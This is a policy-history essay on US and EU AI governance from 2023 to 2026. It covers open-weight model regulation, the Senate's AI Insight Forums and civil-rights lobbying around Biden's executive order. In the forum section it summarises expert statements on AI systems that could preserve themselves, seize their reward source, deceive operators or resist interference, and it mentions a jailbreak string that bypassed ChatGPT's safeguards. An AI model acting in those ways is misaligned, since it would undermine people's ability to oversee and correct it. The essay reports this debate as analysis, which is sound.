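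The drafters could have drawn both halves of section 4.6, on the benefits and the dangers of openness, from arguments made in Washington well before the autumn. The senators had set out both in June, Meta had published its backers' names in July, and LeCun had testified in September. The section shares no distinctive wording with any of them. Mozilla's statement, Clegg's remarks, the investors' letter and the AI Alliance all came after section 4.6.

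The advocates' appeals came in time for the consultation that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, opened on 26 February 2024 with *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). In March, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, sent the department a joint letter urging the White House and Congress to "exercise great caution" about regulating the publication of open models (Mozilla, 2024).

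NTIA published its report on 30 July. The agency considered restricting open weights, monitoring them, or accepting and promoting openness, and it chose monitoring. It concluded that the government should not restrict the weights "at this time" but should collect evidence, evaluate the risks and keep the ability to respond quickly if a specific danger appeared. Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) describes officials as assessing marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add to those of AI in general. This put the burden of proof on people who wanted restrictions, and evidence like the begging letter the senators cited could not meet it.

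The report was close to what the advocates had requested, and they had taken part in the process that led to it. This is better evidence of their influence than there is for anything in the order. But NTIA's lack of knowledge was another reason for its conclusion. According to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), officials admitted that the report offered "relatively little insight" into future models and called the added risks and benefits extremely difficult to measure. A cautious agency might have recommended more research regardless of who had written to it.

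Monitoring also does not resolve Hassabis's objection. If officials discover only after an open model's release that it is dangerous, they can warn people and strengthen defences, but they cannot withdraw it. To prevent the harm, they would have to test the model before release or learn enough from similar closed models to predict the danger. The order's reporting requirement could have helped with this, but it ended with the order in January 2025.

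### Paris, Berlin and the EU AI Act

Open-source advocates had started earlier in Brussels. In 2023 GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons and three other organisations responded to a draft of the AI Act with a joint position paper. They wanted exemptions for research and non-commercial work, and thought legal duties should fall on the people who put a model to use. The European Parliament's June text already exempted many open-source components, though not foundation models.

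The pressure in November came from companies that wanted to avoid heavy regulation of foundation models, whether or not the weights were open. France's Mistral published model weights, but Germany's Aleph Alpha mostly sold access to closed models. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), Germany, France and Italy suddenly turned against such regulation at a technical meeting of EU governments on 9 November, and Parliament's representatives reportedly walked out two hours early. Mistral was well connected in Paris. One of its co-founders, the former digital minister Cédric O, signed the Mozilla statement, as did Barrot, who was digital minister in November.

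France, Germany and Italy agreed a joint paper by 18 November. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation", which The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* explains as a voluntary code that would bind the companies that signed it, with no penalties at first. According to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*, the governments reasoned that the risks lie in how people apply AI and not in the technology itself. Clegg, Ng and the British Computer Society had all drawn the same distinction.

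Critics replied that a foundation model can contain biases or security weaknesses that every product built on it will inherit. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum on constitutional law, published an objection that the proposal had no outside checks or sanctions, and reported that AI experts had sent a letter of protest to the German government on 28 November. Against the three governments' wishes, the provisional deal of 8 December included binding rules for foundation models, which the final Act calls general-purpose AI models. BABL AI's *France, Germany, and Italy Reach Agreement on AI Regulation* notes that authorities can enforce those rules with penalties.

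Open-source developers got an exemption. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it do not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training material.

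The exemption does not cover the most capable models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, even if they give the weights away. European legislators accepted the advocates' argument for smaller models but shared Hassabis's concern about the largest ones.

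The result looks more like an extension of the earlier open-source campaign than a success for Mistral and Aleph Alpha. GitHub and its partners had asked for relief specifically for open development, while the three governments had asked for relief for everyone. The November lobbying may still have helped by making Parliament more willing to compromise elsewhere, but more lenient treatment of open models was a natural concession even without it.

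### The dispute in 2026

The same argument returned in July 2026 after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open model. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), a White House official claimed that Moonshot had distilled it from Anthropic's Fable 5, meaning that it had trained Kimi K3 on Fable 5's answers. On 24 July, 25 companies and groups responded to talk of restrictions with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. They asked Washington to use targeted legal measures against unlawful copying, leave distillation otherwise alone, and give researchers easier access to computing power and data.

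The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* reported that Mozilla, Meta, Mistral, IBM and Andreessen Horowitz signed. Nvidia and Microsoft, which had stayed out of the AI Alliance in 2023, now led the campaign. Microsoft's change is the more striking because its president, Brad Smith, had told Congress in 2023 that he supported licences for AI. The signatories repeated the old argument that outsiders make open models safer by examining them, and added that a few closed models would be "single points of failure". They also emphasised keeping America ahead of its rivals more than the advocates of 2023 had.

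Much now depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones. While closed models lead, their developers and governments can look for dangerous abilities in them before similar abilities become freely available. This makes NTIA's policy of watching and waiting more workable than it would be if open models led. The lag also limits how long the safeguards on closed models are useful, because an ability that a company restricts today may later appear in a model anyone can download. If the White House official was right about Kimi K3, distillation can shorten the lag and leave defenders less time to secure the targets that Narayanan and colleagues wanted them to protect.

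## The Senate's AI Insight Forums

In the autumn of 2023, senators heard from nearly every side of the dispute at majority leader Chuck Schumer's nine closed AI Insight Forums. Attendees included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Arvind Narayanan, Margaret Mitchell, Andrew Ng and several union presidents. Most of the forums came too late to affect that autumn's main decisions. Only two took place before Biden signed the executive order on 30 October, and the one on "doomsday scenarios" was held on 6 December, five weeks after both the order and the Bletchley Declaration.

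### Schumer's plan

In a speech on 21 June 2023, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, Schumer said he had spent months talking to more than 100 developers, executives, researchers and advocates. SAFE stands for security, accountability, foundations (meaning democracy, liberty and civil rights) and explainability. He put innovation ahead of all four and called it the "north star". He argued that Congress needed safety rules partly because people who thought AI unsafe would slow or stop its development.

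Schumer counted both foreign enemies armed with AI and the possibility that American workers might lose their jobs to it as security concerns. He did not mention extinction, although the extinction statement had been published only three weeks earlier. But he listed "the risk of being unable to manage this technology altogether" among the real dangers, and he promised a forum on doomsday scenarios.

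Schumer thought ordinary hearings, where each senator asks questions for five minutes, would be too slow for AI. He wanted experts who disagreed to argue around a table, and he promised to invite some sceptics. The Senate's committees would still write the bills. Schumer ran the forums with Senators Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds and Todd Young, both Republicans.

| Date in 2023 | Subject | Guests | Some of those invited |
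|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Opening session | 22 | Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Maya Wiley, Deborah Raji |
| 24 October | Innovation | 21 | Marc Andreessen, Max Tegmark, Alondra Nelson |
| 1 November | Workforce | 15 | Leaders of five unions |
| 1 November | High-impact uses | 16 | Arvind Narayanan, Margaret Mitchell |
| 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 | Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law |
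| 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 | Mark Surman of Mozilla |
| 29 November | Transparency and copyright | 19 | Leaders of actors' and journalists' unions |
| 6 December | Long-term risk and "doomsday scenarios" | 17 | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Ng |
| 6 December | National security | 21 | Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google |

### Who was in the room

*US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023), published by the news site Tech Policy Press, lists 108 guests across the first six forums: 44 from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from academia. Industry was the largest group but not a majority. The civil society category includes unions, civil-rights groups and think tanks as far apart politically as the Center for American Progress and the Heritage Foundation. After the seventh forum, 13 of 127 guests had come from unions.

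The mix of guests varied widely by subject. Unions supplied a third of the guests at the session on the workforce. At the session on national security, most guests were former officials or came from technology companies, defence companies and security think tanks, while one union and two civil-liberties organisations also attended. Schumer put the first few questions at that session to Schmidt, who wanted the government to spend more on military AI.

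People who studied present harms got a fair but hurried hearing on 1 November. Narayanan told the senators that some products, such as software that judges job applicants from video, do not seem to work for anyone, which is a different problem from bias. He suggested minimum performance standards for systems that make important decisions about people. Bonnie Castillo, head of the union National Nurses United, wanted employers to have to show that a technology was safe and fair before using it on patients.

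The session on high-impact uses allowed two hours for 16 guests, or seven and a half minutes each. Several people told Miller that Hoan Ton-That, the head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI, got a notable share of that time. Dominique Harrison, who studies racial equity, wanted to respond to what the banks had said about AI's benefits in lending but never got another turn to speak.

### The first forum

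More than 65 senators came to the opening session on 13 September. VentureBeat named Musk, Altman, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jensen Huang of Nvidia among the guests. The guests also included Maya Wiley, head of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights; Liz Shuler, president of the union federation AFL-CIO; and Janet Murguía, head of the Latino civil-rights organisation UnidosUS. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher, also attended. She had worked with Joy Buolamwini on audits showing that commercial face-analysis software made more mistakes with darker-skinned women.

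Schumer asked whether the government needed to play a part in regulating AI, and every guest raised a hand. This agreement meant little, since he had not asked what the rules should cover or who should have to follow them. The guests disagreed about the details. Some wanted a new AI agency, while others preferred to rely on existing bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

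The technology guests disagreed about the risk. Musk told reporters afterwards that AI was a danger to civilisation and needed a referee. According to the Washington Post, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology said that his team had spent about $800 stripping the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2, and that the model then produced instructions for making a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that people could already find such information online. Both remarks could be true, and the useful question was how much the model added to what people could find with a search engine. The Commerce Department asked the same question about open models the following year.

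Wiley, Shuler, Murguía and Raji raised different concerns, about people whom employers, landlords and police already judge with software. The topics Miller recorded from the day include several of these: work, privacy, facial recognition and high-risk uses of AI. But outsiders could learn about the discussion only from official statements, remarks to the press and leaks, so it is hard to tell how much attention the senators gave each side.

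### Complaints about secrecy and money

Senators at the first forum could listen but not ask questions. Elizabeth Warren, who attended, called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent" and wondered why even the press was kept out. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University who attended a later forum, was unhappy that the first one, perhaps the most visible of the series, was unbalanced. About 60% of its guests were well-known figures from big technology companies.

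The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group (Schumer and his three partners) closed the doors because, as it wrote in its May 2024 policy roadmap, it wanted an "unvarnished discussion" between people who seldom talk to each other. Privacy can help with that, and guests at later sessions told Miller that they could speak more freely than at a hearing. But it also protects people from having to explain themselves in public. At Yann LeCun's public committee hearing six days after the first forum, Senator Ron Wyden asked whether Meta would support his bill on biased algorithms, and anyone watching could see that LeCun did not commit himself.

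In October, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for AI specialists to work as fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that selected and trained the fellows. Critics told Politico that the programme was pushing Washington to focus on distant catastrophes and to favour licensing rules that would help leading AI companies. Horizon and Open Philanthropy denied using the fellows to promote particular policies.

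The payments show that a foundation worried about catastrophic risk had helped to choose some of the people advising legislators, but not that those people changed anything. To find out, someone would have to compare the bills and questions of offices that had a fellow with those of similar offices that did not. Even that comparison could mislead, because legislators already interested in AI were the most likely to want a fellow.

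### The "doomsday" session

Besides the four hosts, only Senators Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla attended any of the session on 6 December. According to *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), Schumer began by recalling the pause letter and said he wanted to discuss the risks in "concrete and sober terms". He then gave each guest 30 seconds to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)", the probabilities they put on a disastrous and a good outcome from artificial general intelligence.

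Russell refused, telling Miller that the danger was a decision problem and that people were "not just trying to predict the weather here". He also noticed that the guests who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. That is a good reason to be careful with their answers, but it does not show that they were wrong. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic also attended, and critics such as Ng believed that leading AI companies had an interest in making the danger sound large.

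Guests could write statements of up to five pages before the forum. The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists 15 of the 17 guests. Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, the only union representative there, is one of the two not listed.

#### Those who feared losing control

Bourgon (2023) made the most alarming case in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*. His non-profit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. He expected developers to build such systems soon, and he did not expect progress to stop at the human level, because machines had kept improving at chess after they beat people. He wrote that engineers train today's systems without understanding what results. He thought human extinction was the most likely outcome if they built something smarter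 than people before learning how to give it reliable goals.

Bourgon supported the early steps of this argument better than the last one. Many researchers agreed that nobody could explain how large models work. But he based the claim that extinction is the most likely outcome mainly on his institute's own assessment and a comparison with species that humans have wiped out without malice. He said plainly that existing systems posed no such threat.

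In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) made a weaker claim, calling catastrophe "a distinct possibility, not a remote one". He described three ways an AI system might acquire a harmful goal. Someone could deliberately tell it to preserve itself above all else. Its makers could fail to instil the limits they wanted, as when researchers found a string of characters that made ChatGPT ignore its safeguards. Or a system trained with rewards could come to pursue the reward itself and take control of whatever supplies it. He admitted that confidence about such dangers is limited until scientists reproduce them in a laboratory.

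Bengio also described how people could lose control of AI without it rebelling. Companies and armies might hand it one decision after another because their rivals were doing so and because checking its work was slow and expensive. This is close to what many ethics researchers were already complaining about, since an official who accepts an algorithm's decision without checking it also gives up some control.

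Russell (2023) put the risks of current systems first in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, and called biased decisions, disinformation and job losses serious. His argument about later systems concerned badly specified goals. He wrote that social media algorithms built to maximise clicks have learned to manipulate people, and that a more capable system could also deceive its operators or stop them from interfering. He thought the problem was worse with language models, because nobody knows what goals they have learned from imitating human writing.

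Bengio and Russell both wanted developers to prove that a powerful system is safe before releasing it, as drug companies must with a medicine. For the most dangerous systems, Bengio also wanted proof before training was finished. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute had made the same comparison with medicines in April, and Castillo wanted much the same from hospitals. People with very different fears had asked for the same kind of legal requirement, though they wanted companies to prove different things. A test showing that a model cannot copy itself onto other computers does not show whether it treats patients fairly.

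Bengio and Russell were less likely to agree with the open-source advocates. Bengio wanted a regulator to decide whether anyone could publish a very powerful model's weights. Russell proposed a short list of forbidden behaviours, including breaking into other computers and defaming real people. He also wanted every copy of an open model to register itself and contain code that lets a regulator shut it down. Since anyone who has the weights can change the software that runs them, that rule would probably amount to a ban on open models.

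Bourgon went further still, asking for a licensing office, a register of advanced chips and an alliance of countries that would keep the hardware for frontier AI in a few monitored places, with no exception for armies.

#### Those who doubted it

Ng tried to show how small the risk was by multiplying three guesses. He guessed that there was less than a one in 1,000 chance that a leading system would adopt a goal that involved wiping out humanity, a one in 100 chance that no other AI system would raise the alarm or stop it, and a one in 100 chance that it would obtain the means to kill everyone. The result was one in ten million over a century. Huw Price and Matthew Connelly had suggested the same figure in July as a rough threshold below which people might safely ignore a danger to the whole species.

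Breaking a vague fear into steps is useful because people can then argue about each one. But the answer depends almost entirely on Ng's assumptions, which he himself called debatable. A one in ten chance at each step would give a total of one in 1,000, ten thousand times his estimate. The steps may also not be independent. If a leading system went wrong because nobody knew how to give AI reliable goals, the rival systems that Ng expected to stop it might have the same fault.

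Ng's proposals were more cautious than his conclusion. He wanted Congress to pay NIST and the Department of Energy to work out realistic disaster scenarios and estimate their odds. He also wanted tougher transparency rules for companies with many users, arguing that a chatbot with 100 million users can do more harm than one with 100. He objected to the executive order's use of computing power to measure danger, comparing this to regulating electric motors by horsepower.

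In *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, Casado (2023), a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, warned that "AI doomerism" was itself a danger because it could lead to rules that suppress open-source software, favour large companies and let China catch up. He complained that people predicting the end of humanity offered little or no data. But he repeated his firm's false claim that the industry had solved the problem of seeing how models reach their conclusions. Russell told the same meeting that the workings of these models were largely impossible to understand.

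In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Omaar (2023), an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, thought that talk of "God-like AI" was repeating an old mistake. Omaar saw the closest precedent in the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. One weakness of the comparison is that physicists could answer that fear with evidence, because cosmic rays have struck the Earth at higher energies than the collider's for billions of years, while nobody has a similar natural test for advanced AI.

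Omaar accepted that legislators could not tell which experts were right. She proposed an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial life, that would define artificial general intelligence, design tests for it and plan what to do if it appeared. The institute would be cheap and harm nobody, but it would do little to prevent a disaster if the first system to pass the test were already out of control.

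Haven (2023) argued in *Written Statement of Janet Haven* that Congress should deal first with present harms: racial bias in medicine, arbitrary decisions about benefits, and abuses in policing and at work. She agreed that a doomsday was possible but objected that predictions of one are "unprovable and unfalsifiable", whereas governments acted against nuclear weapons after people had seen what they do. Haven directed Data & Society, a research institute in New York, and sat on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which had taken a similar view in October.

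"Unfalsifiable" is too strong a word for the whole subject. Haven herself noted that researchers had tested whether language models could help someone make new poisons, so at least that route to catastrophe can be studied by experiment. The example still supports her main argument that laws against present harms would create the tools for dealing with later ones. Compulsory tests, reports and a right to refuse AI would be useful whether a system was denying someone a home or threatening the electricity supply. Okezue Bell, who led the youth organisation Fidutam, told Miller that many guests had made similar arguments.

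The right to refuse AI that she argued for would not help against a system that a foreign government or a careless company had already released. Bourgon's and Bengio's proposals about chips and international agreements were meant for that case.

Ng, Casado and Haven all told the senators that fear of catastrophe could draw attention away from real problems, but none of them gave evidence that it had done so in Congress. They also disagreed about what Congress should do. Haven wanted new legal duties across the economy, while Casado wanted Congress to leave most developers alone.

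By December, forum participants were responding to the executive order. Bengio called it an important first step because it would require developers to report their largest models, but noted that it did not impose controls. Haven recommended it to Congress as a model for protecting civil rights, while Ng attacked it.

Schumer accepted arguments from each side in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023). He wanted rules for long-term risks as well as short-term ones such as bias and disinformation, and he wanted federal support for research on making AI follow its designers' intentions. He also thought that open-source competition could improve safety. He told reporters afterwards that the panellists had taken a calmer approach, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*. One guest, however, had written for the meeting that extinction was the most likely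 outcome.

### The roadmap and the reply to it

In its May 2024 roadmap, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group thanked more than 150 experts and gave Senate committees a long list of suggestions. It urged the government to raise spending on non-defence AI research to at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible. The group took that figure from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which published its final report in 2021, before the forums began.

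The roadmap discusses catastrophic risk in muted language. The senators mentioned "potential doomsday scenarios" last in their list of AI's risks, and gave the December session the milder title "Safeguarding Against AI Risks". They supported funding for the new US AI Safety Institute and for assessing whether AI worsens chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They also asked committees to consider rules based on what a system can do, and to work out when developers should have to test a model before release. They did not adopt Bengio's proposals to make developers prove safety and to give a regulator an off-switch.

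The senators were just as cautious on civil rights. They wrote that existing laws on discrimination and consumer protection must apply to AI, and that opaque systems may be unacceptable where the law requires someone to explain a decision. But they noted only that "some have concerns" about disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages one group even if nobody intends it. Haven had asked for enforceable duties, but the senators asked committees to explore how AI affects different groups "both positively and negatively". Their language was weak for a problem the Supreme Court had recognised in employment law in 1971.

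Neither framing was therefore especially successful. The senators treated both kinds of harm as subjects for further study and were most definite about funding innovation, which Schumer had named as his first priority before the forums began.

Civil-society organisations replied to the roadmap the same month with Friends of the Earth's *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat*, which they called a "shadow report". Meredith Whittaker signed it as an adviser to AI Now, along with Rishi Bharwani of the advocacy group Accountable Tech, Meg Young of Data & Society and several law professors. They thought the senators had favoured the industry, and they wanted Congress to pass protections for the public instead of paying for more AI. They had a strong case on the spending, but it is hard to claim that the senators had never heard from their side, because Haven, Narayanan and the union leaders had all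 attended the forums.

Congress ended its session in January 2025 without passing a general AI law. The later law that most clearly matches the roadmap is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The working group had supported considering legislation on such images, and Amy Klobuchar, who attended several forums, introduced the bill with Ted Cruz a month after the roadmap came out. But senators were worried about fake sexual images before the forums. Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had raised them with Meta on 6 June 2023, two weeks before Schumer announced his plan.

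## Civil-rights organisations and the US executive order

While senators were still gathering opinions, Biden could order federal agencies to change how they used AI. From July 2023, civil-rights organisations pressed him to make the agencies follow the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which his staff had written. They got binding rules for much of the civilian federal government, including its police, but not for national security systems or for the states, cities and other bodies that spend federal grants.

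### Five principles without legal force

According to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *What is the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights?*, the office spent a year collecting views from the public, industry and other experts. It published the Blueprint in October 2022, with five principles for automated systems:

- "Safe and effective systems", which developers test before anyone relies on them.
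- "Algorithmic discrimination protections", so that software does not treat people worse because of their race, sex or disability, for example.
- "Data privacy", including limits on collecting data that a system does not need.
- "Notice and explanation", so that people know when a system has affected them and why.
- "Human alternatives, consideration, and fallback", meaning a person to turn to when the system fails or when someone would rather not use it.

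In a disclaimer in *About this Document*, the office stated that the Blueprint was non-binding and was not government policy. An agency could ignore all five principles as long as its software broke no existing law. The HR Policy Association (2022), which represents personnel executives at large companies, pointed its members to the disclaimer and called the document a step back from the White House's original plan.

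The office had considered something stronger when it began the project. Litigation Conferences reports that its early ideas included having the government refuse to buy software that violated the principles, or require contractors to use technology that respected them. The civil-rights groups later asked for much the same. They had to persuade the White House only that agencies should be required to follow the principles, not that the principles were right. This made the request easier to grant, but it also makes it difficult to measure the effect of the lobbying.

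### Harris's meeting of 12 July

Vice President Harris invited ten leaders of consumer, labour and civil-rights organisations to her ceremonial office on 12 July (Gaynor, 2023, *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of July 12, 2023*). They included Maya Wiley, Liz Shuler and Janet Murguía, who all later attended Schumer's first forum, as well as Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), Harlan Yu of the research group Upturn, and Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode Justice. The others represented older people, disabled people, victims of online abuse and people facing housing discrimination. In May Harris had met four AI chief executives but no union or civil-rights group, so the July meeting partly answered the complaint that the people affected were left out.

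Givens (2023) published what she told Harris in *CDT CEO Joins Vice President Harris Roundtable on AI, Civil Rights*. She worried that interest in generative AI and in the long-term dangers of very capable models might draw officials away from harms that Americans were already suffering. This was a mild form of the distraction argument, because she asked officials to keep up their work on present harms while they dealt with other issues, not to drop the long-term risks. She offered no evidence that anyone in the White House had been distracted, and she praised the administration for working on AI before it made headlines.

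Most of her remarks were practical. She wanted a single policy, based on the Blueprint, for all AI the government develops, buys, uses or funds. She also suggested narrower directives, for example on discrimination in federally funded programmes and on the hiring software federal contractors use. She wanted regulators to issue more guidance and bring more cases, perhaps with help from a shared technical team.

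Givens and Harris both called the supposed conflict between innovation and protection a "false choice". Harris did not get the phrase from Givens. Gaynor's report includes a White House background note, apparently written the day before, which said that Harris would use it. The note also mentions scams against older people, a biased algorithm that denied women job interviews, and warehouse workers whose automated trackers forced them to skip breaks. The White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* (2023) later credited the visitors with sharing those three examples. The visitors may have supplied them in advance, but the readout is not evidence that officials learned anything at the meeting.

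### The letters to the White House

On 21 July the White House said it was preparing an executive order on AI. On 3 August nine organisations sent Biden and Harris the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Letter to the White House on Forthcoming AI Executive Order*. The signatories were the organisations led by Wiley, Givens and Murguía, along with the Center for American Progress, Data & Society, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, the NAACP, Public Citizen and Public Knowledge.

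The civil-rights organisations based their case on the federal government's size. It is the country's largest employer and one of its largest buyers of technology, so companies that want federal contracts have a reason to meet federal standards, and may then sell the improved products to other customers. The organisations also argued that "AI systems that are biased are broken and not fit for purpose". On this view, a purchasing official can reject a discriminatory product as defective without first proving that it breaks the law.

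That argument works well for a face-recognition system that misidentifies Black people more often than white people, but less well for software that accurately predicts an outcome produced by discrimination. The American Civil Liberties Union gave the example of predictive policing software in *Centering Equity, Safety, and Non-Discrimination in an Executive Order on AI* (2023), which it sent to Harris the same day. The software learns from arrest records, and police have watched some neighbourhoods much more closely than others. It may correctly predict where officers will make arrests and still direct them unfairly. A buyer therefore needs to ask what a system is for as well as whether it works.

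The ACLU gave more evidence of present harm than the nine groups did. It knew of at least five Black men whom police had wrongfully arrested after faulty face-recognition matches. It described tenant-screening reports that contain errors, harm Black and Latino applicants most, and leave people unable to find out why a landlord rejected them. It also complained that the public knew almost nothing about the AI that the FBI, the CIA and the National Security Agency were building or using. Its proposals covered private companies as well as the government's own software, and would have agencies draw up plans to enforce existing civil-rights laws against companies that discriminate through AI.

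On 7 August, five groups made a more technical request in Upturn's *Letter to the Biden-Harris Administration on their forthcoming AI Executive Order* (2023). They wanted agencies to encourage or require companies to collect or infer sensitive information, such as race, to test their systems for discrimination. A lender that does not know its applicants' race cannot easily tell whether its software rejects Black applicants more often. But the nine groups had just asked for strict limits on collecting sensitive data, and Data & Society signed both letters. The two requests are compatible only if companies may collect such data solely for testing, which is why the five groups also wanted companies to protect it.

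On 8 August, the National Urban League (2023), a civil-rights organisation with 92 local affiliates, also asked for a binding Blueprint and limits on data collection, but half of its requests concerned AI's benefits. It asked for Black workers to help design AI at every level, and for help with skills and new businesses so that Black communities could share in the profits.

By 5 September the coalition had grown to more than 60 organisations, including the American Federation of Teachers, the Communications Workers of America and the Service Employees International Union. In a joint letter published by the Center for American Progress (2023), the groups repeated the August demands in shorter form. They added that they would "not consider it sufficient" for Biden merely to include the Blueprint in the guidance on agencies' use of AI that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) was already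 writing.

Sixteen Democratic members of Congress supported the civil-rights organisations in a letter on 11 October (Office of Senator Edward Markey, 2023). Markey and Representative Pramila Jayapal led the letter, and Senators Elizabeth Warren, Cory Booker and Ron Wyden signed it. They wanted the principles to apply to national security and law enforcement too. Markey's office's announcement cited a woman who was eight months pregnant when police arrested her for robbery and carjacking because of a false face-recognition match. The letter probably came too late to change the structure of the order, which Biden was due to sign less than three weeks later, but it showed him that part of his own party would welcome binding rules.

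The nine groups, the ACLU, the Urban League and the September coalition did not mention extinction in their letters. They didn't need to, because their demands made sense whether or not AI might one day escape human control. Apart from Givens's warning in July, the campaign sought to get particular rules into the order and was hardly a reply to the extinction framing.

### Opposition from business

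The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, opposed making the Blueprint binding. It told Axios in August that the requirements would be too burdensome and hard to enforce without instructions on how to implement them. Jordan Crenshaw, who ran its technology centre, thought the requirements would not help American competitiveness. He added that making the document compulsory would contradict the White House's promise at the launch that it would be voluntary.

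The complaint about missing instructions was fair but easy to address, since the civil-rights groups wanted OMB to write detailed ones. The point about competitiveness was weaker. The groups' request covered systems that agencies, contractors and grantees use, so a company that did not want to test its product for bias could still sell it to private customers. Crenshaw was right about the change of purpose, but a government may decide that a voluntary document is not enough.

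Axios also reported that industry insiders believed the White House was already drafting the order and might release it that month, so the August letters reached officials while the text could still change.

### What the groups asked for and what they got

Biden ordered OMB to write rules for agencies within 150 days. Its director, Shalanda Young, issued the final version, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), on the deadline, 28 March 2024. It set out what agencies had to do before using AI that affects people's rights or safety. The table compares the nine groups' requests with the order's text, published by the White House, and with Young's guidance.

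| Request in August 2023 | Executive order | OMB guidance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the principles binding on agencies | OMB must set minimum practices, partly from the Blueprint | Agencies must follow the practices or stop using the AI | Largely granted |
| Bind contractors | OMB must align contracts with its guidance; Labor Department must advise contractors on hiring | Rules cover AI that contractors supply to agencies or run for them | Weakened |
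| Bind grantees | Two departments must address states' benefits software | Agencies may set similar conditions for grants but need not | Refused |
| No exemption for police | Justice Department must report on AI in criminal justice | Rules cover police, with exceptions for investigations | Largely granted |
| No exemption for national security | National security systems exempt | Same exemption; intelligence agencies also escape the minimum practices | Refused |
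| Agency plans in 90 days, full implementation in a year | OMB has 150 days to write guidance | Plans due 330 days after the order; practices due after 13 months | Weakened |
| A White House council on AI | White House AI Council created | – | Granted |
| Fuller public inventories and annual progress reports | OMB must expand reporting on risks | Annual inventories include risks; compliance plans every two years | Largely granted |
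| Limits on collecting personal data | OMB must review the personal data that agencies buy | No general limit | Refused |

Under Young's guidance, an agency that wanted software to help decide who qualified for a benefit first had to record the software's purpose, expected benefits and risks, and check the quality of the data behind it. The agency then had to test the software in conditions close to real use, and someone who had not helped to develop it had to review the results. The agency also had to look for significant differences in performance between demographic groups and consult the communities affected.

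Once the software was in use, the agency had to keep monitoring it and tell people when it led to a decision against them. Where practicable, the agency also had to offer human review and a way to opt out. If staff could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, they had to stop using the software for decisions. Four of the Blueprint's five principles, all except data privacy, are easy to recognise in these steps.

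The rules had gaps. They applied when an AI system's output was "a principal basis" for a decision, so an agency could argue that its staff made the decision and the software only advised them. Each agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. Biden also stated in the order that it gave nobody a right to sue. Someone denied a benefit because of faulty software could appeal to the agency or sue under another law, but could not ask a judge to enforce the order.

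Leaving out grantees was the most damaging refusal for the people these groups represent, because state and local governments make most decisions about public benefits and do most policing. In section 7 of the order, Biden addressed some of this through advice to states, which would not lose funding under these instructions if they ignored it. He told the health department to publish a plan for automated systems in state benefit programmes, covering notice, appeals to human reviewers and checks for unjust denials. The agriculture department had to give states similar guidance for the benefits it oversees.

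Other parts of section 7 affected private companies, also mostly through advice. The housing department had to explain how tenant screening could break existing law, and the Attorney General had to bring together the heads of federal civil-rights offices within 90 days. Biden only "encouraged" two financial regulators to consider making lenders check their models for bias, since he had less authority over independent regulators than over his own departments.

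### How far the letters explain the order

The groups had good access to the administration. They met Harris and three senior officials in July, and they copied the August letter to Young and to Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff. Young later signed the guidance, and Biden put the deputy chief of staff for policy in charge of the new council. The groups' timing was also good, since they wrote nearly three months before Biden signed the order.

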